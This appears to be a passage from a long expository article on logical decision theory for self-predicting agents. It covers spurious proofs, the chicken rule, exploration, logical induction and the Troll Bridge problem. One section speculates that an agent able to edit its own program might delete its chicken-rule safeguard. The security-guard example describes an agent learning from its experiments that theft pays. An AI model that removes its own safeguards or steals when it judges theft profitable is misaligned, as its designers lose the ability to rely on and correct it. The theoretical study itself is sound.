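The third assumption seems to make the problem avoidable. If only the action matters, the agent could work out what would happen to a simple program that always takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this, but he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction, and such agents have to reason about their own output. The corollary covers only agents of this design, so it doesn't show that every possible agent has to play chicken.

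### Starting from the best outcome

The proof-based algorithm in Soares and Fallenstein has no separate chicken step, but its search order protects it. It starts with the best outcome and checks, for each policy in turn, whether PA proves that the policy leads to that outcome. (A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. Here it can be a single action.) The algorithm returns the first policy with such a proof. If it finds none, it moves on to the next-best outcome.

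In one blackmail case, a researcher has a copy of an agent's source code and can release a virus that would cost the agent $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The virus would hurt the researcher too, so the researcher releases it only after predicting that the agent will pay. The best outcome for the agent is to lose nothing. The algorithm finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, but it finds a proof that refusing does, because the researcher would predict the refusal and not release the virus. It therefore refuses.

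The search order protects the agent because the agent follows the policy that the search returns. As with Slepnev's first agent, soundness then guarantees that this policy has the outcome PA proved for it. Because the search starts with the best outcome, no policy provably does better, and the search stops before it can use a spurious proof that understates a policy's outcome.

PA can sometimes prove that the agent will reject a particular policy, so Soares and Fallenstein's conclusion that it never can is slightly too strong. Suppose that the agent looks for a utility of 10 first and considers the $10 before the $5. Its first query succeeds and PA can verify this, so PA proves that the agent takes the $10 and not the $5. Spurious statements about the $5 are then provable too, but they do no harm because the agent already has the best outcome.

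The protection disappears when the algorithm evaluates a different program, such as one that always outputs Low. If the search considers Med before High, it recommends Med because it credits Med with the payoff that only High yields. The program outputs Low anyway, so nothing refutes the recommendation. If it considers High first, it gives the right answer, but only because of the order of the list.

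The chicken rule therefore helps an agent evaluate its own actions, but it doesn't explain what it means for an action to have consequences. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a program that always outputs Low, or a rock with "Low" written on it, has any choices to evaluate.

### Versions without an oracle

Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they intend their algorithm to define the best choice, not to run on a computer. Later versions of these agents reduce the need for the oracle in two ways.

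One way to study an agent that uses an oracle nobody can build is to describe the agent and its universe in provability logic. Formulas in this logic contain only the symbol □ (read as "it is provable that"), the usual logical connectives, and letters that stand for sentences. One of its axioms is a form of Löb's theorem. A computer can always decide whether a formula is a theorem of this logic, so we can calculate what the agent would do in a universe that such formulas describe.

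The agent in this version also searches from the best outcome down. It makes the best choice if the theory proves exactly one outcome for each action. *Third-person counterfactuals*, a post on a research forum, points out that the agent has no explicit chicken step, so the theory may fail to give a single outcome for an action that the agent provably rejects. One example is the agent that provably takes the $10 at its first query.

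The other approach limits the length of the proofs. For each action, the agent goes through all proofs in order of length. If it finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes that action immediately. If it finds a proof of the action's utility, it records the utility, finishes checking the proofs of that length, and moves on to the next action. When it has a utility for every action, it takes the action with the highest one. This program stops if PA proves some utility for each action.

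Suppose the shortest proof of a utility for the $10 is 1,000 symbols long. No proof of 1,000 symbols or fewer can show the agent doesn't take the $10. If one did, the agent would find it and take the $10, PA could prove this by tracing the run, and PA would be inconsistent. A proof that first shows the agent won't take the $10 and then derives an absurd payoff by explosion must therefore be longer than 1,000 symbols, so the agent finds the 1,000-symbol proof first.

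This guarantee is weaker than the oracle's. PA can prove what the agent does, but only with proofs too long for the agent to find before acting. The guarantee also covers only spurious proofs that use explosion in this way. To rule out other spurious proofs by the argument of Lemma 2, the search for forbidden proofs must be long enough to include the honest proof and the spurious proof joined together. The designer therefore needs some idea of how long the honest proof is, which brings back the arbitrary length limit that Slepnev wanted to remove.

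Recent work makes reasoning about such limits more reliable, although it deals with games between programs, not the chicken rule. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that read each other's source code and search for proofs of bounded length about what the other will do. They wrote their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a similar library of nine programs.

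One program in the paper by Duclaux and colleagues cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, because Löb's theorem then guarantees that each copy can find the proof it needs. This is a good outcome, although the same theorem leads the five-and-ten agent to a bad choice.

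Duclaux and colleagues also distinguish between a search failing and there being a short proof that it fails. A search for proofs of up to 1,000 symbols may find none, while the shortest proof that the search fails is much longer. A bounded chicken rule relies on this difference, because the agent gets past the rule only when its search fails. Some of the outcomes they study depend on an open question about proof length, and the Lean theorem states this dependence where it applies.

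It is also unknown how much longer proofs can become when Löb's theorem is applied. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a proof of "if P is provable, then P" that is k symbols long. A good explicit upper bound would let a designer calculate how far two programs have to search before they cooperate. It would also help show how much searching exposes an unprotected agent to a spurious proof.

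### What the agent gives up

The chicken rule works by keeping the agent ignorant of its own choice. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. He also takes his theorem as a small piece of evidence that the sabotage may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

A less drastic option is to let the agent prove what it will do and then ignore the proof. A contributor to the forum discussion *But how do you avoid proving with certainty that p=1/2?* had designed an agent that did this, then considered replacing its proof system with one that couldn't prove what the agent does. The contributor didn't know how to build such a system but thought the chicken rule was the place to start. However, the rule was developed for systems that contain every consequence of their axioms, and no real reasoner has worked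 out all the consequences of what it believes.

Real reasoners also learn about themselves by observation. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures the number on a bill just before choosing it, and never at any other time. Brain scans can therefore reveal that it is about to take the $5. If the agent sees the scans and adds what they show to its theory, it can prove that it won't take the $10. The chicken rule then makes it take the $10, so what it learned from the scans turns out to be false. Soundness is a reasonable assumption for the axioms of arithmetic, but much less so for a theory that includes generalisations from experience.

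The rule can be dangerous when a premise is wrong, because it makes the agent take any action it has proved it won't take, however bad the action is. An agent choosing between two bills risks $5, but if an agent walking along a cliff proves from a mistaken premise that it won't jump, the rule makes it jump.

Benson-Tilsen also leaves open whether an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program. PA can't prove its own soundness, so an agent that relies on PA can't rule out that the chicken step will one day make it do something terrible. The rule's benefit also depends on PA being sound, so the agent may be unable to prove that the rule helps it. It might therefore delete the rule, and then spurious proofs could mislead it again.

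### A universe that looks for proofs

Even if PA is sound and the agent keeps its protection, the rule only makes the supposition "I take the $10" consistent, and what follows from the supposition can still be wrong.

In a modified universe, the $5 still yields 5, and the $10 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case taking it yields 0. This exception should never matter, because a sound theory doesn't prove that an agent won't take an action it does take. A program that simply takes the $10 gets 10, but the agent that searches from the best outcome down takes the $5.

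To see why, let Q be the statement "if the agent takes the $10, then PA proves that it doesn't".

1. Suppose that PA proves Q. Then PA also proves that taking the $10 yields 0, since Q says that the exception applies.
2. Suppose that the agent takes the $10 anyway. PA proves that the $5 yields 5, so the agent's search never gets as far as a utility of 0. The agent must have found a proof that the $10 yields 10 or 5.
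3. PA then proves two different utilities for the $10, so it proves that the agent doesn't take it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 establish Q. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem PA proves Q.

If the agent took the $10, Q would imply that PA had proved something false. PA is sound, so the agent takes the $5.

This happens because PA can't exclude nonstandard numbers, some of which may code "proofs" that aren't real proofs. Supposing that the agent takes the $10 is consistent only because there are structures that contain a false proof that it won't, and the search order then makes the agent take it. In those structures, the exception applies and the payoff is 0. The agent therefore judges the $10 by what would happen if its safeguard were triggered, which never happens in reality. The agent gets no warning of this, because PA proves exactly one utility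 for each bill.

This universe violates an assumption of Benson-Tilsen's theorem, because its payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on the agent's action. The derivation also requires the agent and the universe to use the same theory. An agent with a stronger theory might take the $10, but someone could rewrite the exception to refer to that theory.

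## Does replacing proof with probability remove the problem?

The agents in the previous sections reason by proof, so they treat their conclusions as certain. A real agent is rarely certain of anything, including what it is about to do. It may know its own source code perfectly and still not know whether its hardware will run the code correctly. If it gives every action a probability above 0, it never conditions on an action with probability 0, so it never has to divide 0 by 0.

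Replacing proof with probability removes the problem in the plain choice between two bills. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it will take the $10. It knows that U() returns 10 in that case, so "I take the $10 and get 10" also has a probability of one in a thousand. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a conditional probability of 1 that the agent gets 10 if it takes the $10. Its conditional expectation for the $10, meaning the utility it expects after adding "I take the $10" to its beliefs as if it were evidence, is therefore exactly 10. This holds for any nonzero probability of taking the $10.

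Demski and Garrabrant often hear the proposal to replace proof with probability, and they think it often fails. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still follow the usual spurious reasoning within that 95%. An expectation can also be well defined but misleading.

### The cosmic ray

In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but the agent would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If the agent conditions on going right, it expects this damage, so it goes left. If it always goes left only because of this reasoning, something has gone wrong, because the right path itself may be good.

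*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with numbers. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, in which case it will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose the agent is sure that it means to take the $1. It would then take the $100 only if a ray hit it, so its conditional expectation for the $100 is $100 − $1,000 = −$900, and it takes the $1. Its belief is accurate, since on the rare occasions when it does take the $100, it loses $900.

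Conditioning on "I take the $100" throws out every case in which the agent takes the $1, and a ray is present in all the cases that remain, however rare rays are. The conditional expectation depends on how the probability of a ray compares with the probability that the agent means to take the $100. The table shows the conditional expectations when the probability of a ray is one in a million.

| Probability that the agent means to take the $100 | Expectation given that it takes the $100 | Expectation given that it takes the $1 |
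|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$900 | $1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −$400 | $1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about $9 | $1 |
| 1 in 100 | $99.90 | $1 |
| 1 | $100 | −$999 |

The agent prefers the $100 once it thinks that deliberately taking it is about nine times as likely as a ray. Below that ratio it takes the $1, which confirms its belief that it doesn't take the $100. An agent in the last row takes the $100 and confirms the opposite belief, so neither agent's experience moves it towards the other's view.

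Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with noticing in 1977 that an agent of this kind can end up doing anything, whatever it knows about the world, if its beliefs about its own action are extreme enough. They use the point against evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would most like to learn it had taken. A defender could answer that the agent in the first row has bad beliefs about what it will do, and that the theory works for agents with better ones. Discussing a related case, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a theory of rational choice shouldn't need somebody else to identify the best action first and then train the agent to expect it.

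### Making every action likely enough

The chicken rule made an agent take any action that it had proved it wouldn't take. The closest equivalent for probabilities is to take an action at once if its probability is exactly 0. If the agent's beliefs about itself are accurate, no available action can then have probability 0, and every conditional expectation is well defined. But the rule guarantees nothing about their values. It also doesn't help with the cosmic ray, which gives "I take the $100" a probability of one in a million even in the first row of the table, so the rule never applies.

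Benson-Tilsen suspects the rule may achieve even less. He considers an agent whose beliefs are a probability distribution over complete theories of the world. He uses a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which such a distribution can describe its own probabilities as precisely as one likes, but never exactly. In this framework, the rule may give an action only an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The agent would never take such an action, so it would never see the result.

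A stronger rule, which needs no randomness, sets a threshold ε (epsilon), such as one in a hundred, and makes the agent take any action whose probability falls below it. If the agent becomes too sure that it will take the $1, the rule makes it take the $100. If it foresees this and raises its probability of taking the $100 to at least ε, the rule no longer applies. The agent therefore can't consistently be both confident and correct that it will avoid the $100. If it predicts itself well over many similar choices, it will take each action at least about ε of the time.

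The third rule, ε-exploration, has the agent act at random with probability ε, so it tries every action even if its beliefs about itself are poor. The fourth row of the table shows an agent in the cosmic-ray problem that randomly goes for the $100 one time in a hundred. Nearly all the times it takes the $100 are now harmless experiments, so it expects $99.90 and takes the $100 from then on, except when it explores. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that explores and plays similar games often enough can eventually learn realistic expectations, provided that one of its hypotheses fits the world.

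With this method, the agent sometimes takes actions it has good reason to avoid. If it walks along a cliff every day and jumps off as an experiment one time in a hundred, it will survive about three months on average. The method also helps little with a decision that comes up only once.

### Why exploration has to come as a surprise

Exploration stops working if the agent can tell when it is about to explore. Suppose the agent that usually takes the $1 rolls its die in the morning and sees that it won't explore that day. Only a cosmic ray can now make it take the $100, so its conditional expectation is −$900 again. It has plenty of good data about the $100, but all of it comes from days when it explored, and the agent has no reason to think that the data apply to a day when it won't. Demski and Garrabrant note that a proof-based agent must also be unable to predict its exploration, so that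 it can't prove that it won't take an action.

They suggest the threshold rule as a good way to get this ignorance, because the agent's own confidence triggers it. A random number generator is safe only if the agent can't predict its output, and a clever agent may learn to predict the kind computers normally use.

An agent might hope to get the benefits of exploration without the bad actions by only imagining the experiments. It could consider slightly wrong beliefs that give every action a small probability, then find the limit of the conditional expectations as those probabilities shrink towards zero. In the two-bill problem, the expectation for the $10 stays at 10 throughout, so the agent takes the $10 without trying the $5.

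This fails if the programs' imagined slips are correlated. Suppose two programs share a goal. The first can end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which can choose a payoff of 0.5 or 1. Suppose also that in nearly all the imagined cases where the second program slips and chooses 1, the first program slips too and ends the game. The second program then calculates an expected payoff near 0 for choosing 1, so it chooses 0.5. In reality the first program always passes control, so the imagined slip has the same effect as the ray: the second program avoids 1 because of an outcome that never happens.

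### The security guard

Real exploration gives an agent real data about what happens when it acts at random, which may differ from what happens when it acts deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an ε-explorer, in a world of ε-explorers, that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal, and either judges character very well or can read the applicant's source code. A theft committed as an experiment might pay well, because the interviewer may not be able to predict it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But an applicant that steals as a matter of policy looks untrustworthy and is unlikely to get the job. The agent therefore learns from its experiments that stealing is profitable, which is false when it steals on purpose.

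An agent can lose a lot of money this way in a variant of the two-bill problem. On top of the bill it takes, the agent receives $100 multiplied by the probability that a predictor gave to its taking the $5. The predictor knows the agent's habits but can't foresee when it will explore. For any given prediction, taking the $10 yields $5 more than taking the $5. The agent discovers this by exploring, so it learns to take the $10. If it explores by taking the $5 one time in a hundred, it usually gets $10 plus $1, or $11. An agent that took the $5 ninety-nine times in a hundred would usually get $5 plus $99, or $104.

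The experiments would be informative if the predictor could foresee them, because the bonus would then vary with the agent's choice. But the agent must not foresee them, so a predictor that knows only what the agent knows can't foresee them either.

*An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a forum post, calls exploration "a hack" and argues that good decisions shouldn't require a trembling hand. On this view, the right decision theory would need only the uncertainty an agent naturally has. The goal is attractive, but evidential decision theory doesn't meet it, because natural uncertainty about cosmic rays leads its agent to take the $1.

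### A market in unproved statements

Besides doubting its hardware or its dice, an agent can be unsure what its program will output because it hasn't had time to work it out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this last kind of doubt. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016), the theory requires a perfect reasoner to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

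Their alternative works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes one proof after another. The traders are all the betting strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out. (Here "reasonably fast" means in polynomial time, so that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) **A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.**

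This condition forces the market to learn. Suppose a program always outputs an even number, but each run takes years to check. If the market kept selling "the next output is even" at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every time and collect a dollar whenever the theorem prover proved an output even. The profits would grow without limit, so the price has to rise towards $1, and it can do so long before the outputs are proved even. If there is no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents.

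Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a market, that its prices become logically consistent in the limit, and that it learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. The market is far too slow to be practical, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run. They also point out that it is not an algorithm for making decisions.

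A logical inductor therefore seems well suited to an agent that has to consider its own output before knowing what it is. The difficulty is that it learns what the agent does. Suppose the agent faces the two bills every day and keeps taking the $5. The market notices the pattern, and the price of "the agent takes the $10 today" falls towards zero long before anyone could prove what the agent will do. The conditional probability of getting nothing, given that the agent takes the $10, is one price divided by another:

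P(gets 0 | takes $10) = P(takes $10 and gets 0) / P(takes $10)

Suppose the price of a share in "takes $10", the denominator of the conditional probability, has fallen to a hundredth of a cent. A trader can then raise the conditional probability of getting 0 from 0 to 1 by buying shares in "takes $10 and gets 0" until they also cost a hundredth of a cent, and can lose no more than that on each share. *Counterfactual Induction*, a forum post that proposes a replacement based on proof length, gives this as a reason to distrust these conditionals and notes that there are no good results about them for low-probability events.

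The distortion can last forever. Traders can combine shares into a bet that is called off if its condition turns out to be false. If one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets every day that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields nothing, an agent that compares conditional expectations takes the $5. The first bet is then correct and the second is called off, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. These prices satisfy the definition of a logical inductor, and the agent takes the $5 every time. The trader resembles the "truthful and evil" module from the discussion of Slepnev's first agent, because none of its bets is ever shown to be wrong.

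This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that a typical logical inductor would behave this way. It is also easy to prevent in the two-bill problem, where a short proof shows that taking the $10 yields 10. The market only has to give probability 1 to everything already proved and obey the elementary rules of logic at all times. The danger remains where the agent can't prove a payoff in time and has to estimate it from experience. Exploration helps there because the bets on the $10 are then occasionally settled, and the trader loses money. With the threshold rule, the agent ends up taking the $10 in all but a fraction ε of cases.

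### Recent models of agents that predict themselves

Two papers from 2025 build self-prediction into AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans for the highest reward. It treats its actions as inputs to the environment, so it doesn't assign them probabilities and can evaluate an unusual action as easily as any other.

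*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that uses a single probability distribution to predict both its own actions and its observations. This distribution gives every finite history a positive probability, so joint AIXI can condition on any action. Conditioning on an action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it. If joint AIXI expected not to take the action, these may be odd hypotheses, such as one in which its circuits have been damaged.

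Wyeth and Hutter prove that the shift can do harm even in a trivial environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. But they chose these sequences adversarially, and no computer program can generate them. Joint AIXI might never act that way, so they don't know whether it would behave badly in practice. They also show that rescaling the original probabilities, which can add up to less than 1, so that they add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are.

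Another way to limit the harm is to stop actions from counting as evidence about the environment. Self-AIXI, a design from 2023, keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so considering a surprising action doesn't change what it believes about the environment. But this also means it can't use its own choice as evidence of what a copy of itself will do.

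*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. These agents condition on their own actions, which means they treat what they do as evidence about the rest of the universe. Two copies playing a prisoner's dilemma can then cooperate, because each takes its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. The paper adds that today's AI models estimate conditional probabilities anyway.

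The agent can condition on any action if it gives every possible history a positive probability, an assumption called a "grain of uncertainty". One way to satisfy it is to include a universe in which everything happens at random among those the agent considers. The agent then chooses the action with the best conditional expectation and ignores its own prediction of what it will do. A version that needs less computation uses that prediction for the agent's later choices, but still compares every action it could take now.

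A little uncertainty about its own action keeps the agent from dividing by zero, but it doesn't make the answers sensible. Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill has only two hypotheses. In the first, which it considers almost certain, it always takes the $5 and gets 5. In the second, it acts randomly and the payoff is 0, 1, 5 or 10 with equal probability. Conditioning on taking the $10 rules out the first hypothesis, and the second gives an average payoff of 4, so the agent takes the $5. A richer set would include hypotheses in which the agent takes the $10 and gets 10. The expected payoff for the $10 would then depend on how much weight these hypotheses had compared with the random one, and the agent gets no evidence about that while it keeps taking the $5.

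The main convergence theorem doesn't rule this out. If the agent gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions become accurate, but only along the history that its actual choices produce. Meulemans and colleagues prove that groups of such agents converge to what they call a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. They need further conditions to show that the agents approach an equilibrium based on how alike the agents really are.

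## Why do these protections fail in the Troll Bridge problem?

An agent that follows the chicken rule or explores at random may take an action for reasons unrelated to that action's payoff. In the Troll Bridge problem, the payoff depends on why the agent acts, and these protections lead the agent to a false belief about which action is better.

The agent has to get across a river. It can wade through the stream, or it can use a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll knows how the agent reasons and blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as a flaw in its logic. In the basic version, the only dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA, the theory the agent uses for its proofs. The payoffs are:

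- 0 if the agent stays off the bridge
- 10 if it crosses and PA is consistent
- −10 if it crosses and PA is inconsistent

PA is consistent, so the troll never blows up the bridge. A simple program that always crosses therefore gets 10, but the proof-based agent does not cross.

Sam Eisenstat found this result in 2015. The usual introduction to it is *Troll Bridge*, a 2019 post by Abram Demski. Demski thinks, but isn't sure, that Benson-Tilsen made up the troll story.

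### A proof that the bridge will explode

The agent starts from the best payoff and works down, which protects it in the two-bill problem. It asks these questions in order and acts on the first "yes":

- Does PA prove that crossing yields 10? If so, cross.
- Does PA prove that staying yields 10? If so, stay.
- Does PA prove that crossing yields 0? If so, cross.
- Does PA prove that staying yields 0? If so, stay.

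If every answer is "no", the agent stays. But the answer to the last question is always "yes", because staying yields 0 and PA can easily prove it.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Assume □P. (**The first assumption opens.**)
2. Assume that the agent crosses. (**The second assumption opens**, inside the first.)
3. PA proves that crossing yields 10, or PA proves that crossing yields 0. (From the agent's program, which crosses only after one of these proofs.)
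4. PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. (From lines 1 and 3: PA proves two different utilities for crossing.)
5. PA proves that crossing yields 10. (From line 4, by vacuous truth.)
6. PA proves that the agent crosses. (From line 5: the first question gets a "yes", and PA can check this.)
7. PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10. (From lines 4 and 6.)
8. If the agent crosses, its utility is −10. (**The second assumption closes.** This line is P.)
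9. If □P, then P. (**The first assumption closes.**)
10. P. (From line 9, by Löb's theorem.)

PA therefore proves that crossing yields −10. Since PA is sound, the agent gets a "no" to its first three questions and a "yes" to the fourth, so it stays off the bridge.

The order of the assumptions matters. Demski's post opens them in the reverse order and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. Stuart Armstrong objected in the comments that this isn't valid in general. Löb's theorem requires PA to prove "if □P, then P" without further assumptions. If we could use the theorem under any assumption, we could assume that PA is consistent, which is equivalent to "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and derive 0 = 1. PA would then prove the false statement that it is inconsistent. Nobody answered Armstrong in that exchange, but closing both assumptions before applying the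 theorem, as above, avoids the problem. Demski's probabilistic version already uses this order.

### Eisenstat's original example

Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015) presents a version of the problem without a troll, to refute a proposal for recognising real consequences by the length of their proofs. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. Doubling these payoffs and subtracting 10 gives the payoffs for the bridge. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

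Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a short proof of the same conclusion. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and PA is consistent. The agent must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10. PA can prove that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. But action 1 yields 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do. So if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the agent gets 0.

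Eisenstat thinks intuition is right to reject this argument as an account of what would happen. The argument infers from the action that the proof search succeeded, a step he calls "causally backwards" because the search causes the action. Somebody who sees the agent take action 1 can validly infer this, but supposing a different action normally means following its effects while keeping its causes fixed.

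The same argument works for the agent at the bridge, so PA proves that if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent. PA also proves the converse, because an inconsistent PA proves everything, including that crossing yields 10. Supposing in PA that the agent crosses is therefore equivalent to adding the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1". The agent's protection doesn't exclude this supposition, because the supposition is consistent with PA.

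### Refusing to cross and expecting an explosion

Demski doesn't object to the agent's decision not to cross in this version. The agent acts only on proofs, and the safety of the bridge depends on PA being consistent, which PA can't prove. It may be sensible for the agent to avoid a bridge it can't prove is safe.

He objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, which is the belief behind its decision. Being unable to prove that the bridge is safe is only a reason to be unsure about it. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing the bridge.

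Fallenstein describes a universe in which one action wins if PA is consistent and the other wins if it isn't. PA can't prove a payoff for either action, so the agent falls back on its default, which may be wrong. The agent's ignorance is easier to accept here than at the bridge, because the absence of any proved payoff is at least a sign that it lacks information. At the bridge, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, so no information seems to be missing.

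Demski compares this to the Smoking Lesion, a standard problem for evidential decision theory. A lesion gives people an urge to smoke and also causes cancer, but smoking is harmless. Quitting doesn't remove the lesion, so somebody who enjoys smoking has no reason to stop. But smoking is evidence of the lesion, so an agent that follows its conditional expectations quits smoking. At the bridge, an inconsistency would play the role of the lesion, because it would make the agent cross and also make the troll blow up the bridge. In both problems, the agent treats its own action as an observation and infers something bad about itself.

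Demski is dissatisfied with the usual smoking lesion problem and has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". He has often defended evidential decision theory against this kind of criticism, but says his defences don't work in Troll Bridge.

### An agent that can weigh risks

An agent with probabilities ought to do better. If it thinks that PA is very probably consistent, a small risk of losing 10 shouldn't put it off a likely gain of 10. Demski's second version tests this with an agent that gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and probability 0 to whatever PA refutes. Suppose that it gives everything else some probability in between. It follows three rules:

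- If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
- If the probability of staying is 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stay if they are equal.

The first two rules are a chicken rule for probabilities. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. P is the same sentence as before:

1. Assume □P. (**The first assumption opens.**)
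2. Assume that the agent crosses. (**The second assumption opens.**)
3. The agent crosses because of the first rule or because crossing has the higher conditional expectation. (From its program.)
4. Crossing doesn't have the higher expectation. (From line 1: the agent is certain of P, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.)
5. The agent crosses because of the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10. (From lines 3 and 4.)
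6. P. (**The second assumption closes.**)
7. If □P, then P. (**The first assumption closes.**)
8. P. (By Löb's theorem.)

The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10. Since PA is sound, the first rule never applies, so the agent compares −10 with 0 and stays.

The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the explosion cost only 0.000001. Line 4 would still hold, since it requires only that an explosion be worse than staying, and the agent would give up a gain of 10 to avoid losing a millionth. If the agent weighed the risk instead, with a probability q of an explosion, crossing would be worth

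10 × (1 − q) − 0.000001 × q

This is positive unless q is greater than about 0.9999999, so an agent could be 99.9% sure its logic was broken and still have good reason to cross.

Here the agent makes a real mistake. It could have crossed and received 10, and unlike the proof-based agent, it can act without certainty.

The cosmic ray problem misled only agents with unfortunate starting beliefs. In the Troll Bridge problem, better starting beliefs don't help, because a proof overrides them. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski's first test of a genuine Troll Bridge problem is that the agent must refuse to cross regardless of its starting beliefs. If the refusal depended on a strong suspicion that PA was inconsistent, it would be quite reasonable.

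No real agent knows everything PA proves. One commenter, Andrew Sauer, therefore argued that an agent with sensible guesses about logic would notice that crossing looks favourable and cross. Demski answered that such an agent still becomes certain of whatever it sees proved, and that it will eventually see this proof. Another reader pointed out that □P then has to mean "the agent will find a proof of P", because a proof the agent never finds can't affect what it does. Demski agreed. With this meaning of □P, the argument needs the bounded-search version of Löb's theorem and further assumptions to ensure that the search finds the right proof.

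An agent could also avoid the problem by trusting proofs slightly less than completely. Demski finds this unprincipled because, by the usual standards for beliefs, an agent improves its beliefs by bringing them closer to what it can prove, and doing so here would make it stop crossing. He knows of no principle about beliefs that would tell the agent to keep doubting proofs slightly in this one case.

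### Crossing safely for years, then stopping

If the agent sometimes crossed at random to explore, it might discover that the bridge is safe. But crossing because of a coin toss is also crossing for a dumb reason, so in Demski's third version the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses while exploring.

The agent in this version faces the bridge repeatedly. In a small fraction of rounds, it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. In the others, it follows the rules of the probabilistic agent, except that it breaks ties at random. Suppose that PA proves that crossing yields −10 in a particular round, and that the agent crosses in that round. The agent is certain of both payoffs, so it would cross only if it were exploring or PA were inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing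 does yield −10, and Löb's theorem again turns this implication into a proof that crossing yields −10.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), Demski had already sketched a similar argument for an agent that uses a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues' market in mathematical statements. In the sketch, staying yields 5, and crossing yields 0 if the agent is exploring and 10 if it isn't. The market's traders may start out correctly predicting that crossing deliberately yields more than staying.

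But the market's prices eventually come to reflect proofs. After enough rounds, a proof that crossing yields 0 in the current round would stop the agent from crossing except when exploring, so crossing would yield 0. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields 0 in every sufficiently late round. Once the market's prices reflect this proof, the agent crosses only when exploring.

*Troll Bridge* describes how the agent may cross for a long time, collecting the good payoff each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Once it finds the proof, it never deliberately crosses again. Its record of safe crossings doesn't refute the theorem, which is only about later rounds. When exploration later makes it cross, the bridge explodes each time, as the agent expects.

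As an extra safeguard, the agent in the 2017 sketch uses an early, less informed state of the market to choose a policy for using the later state. This solves several other problems, because the agent commits before it learns facts that would lead it to behave badly. At the bridge, the safeguard only delays the failure. The early state must become better informed over time for the agent to learn anything, so it eventually includes the proof.

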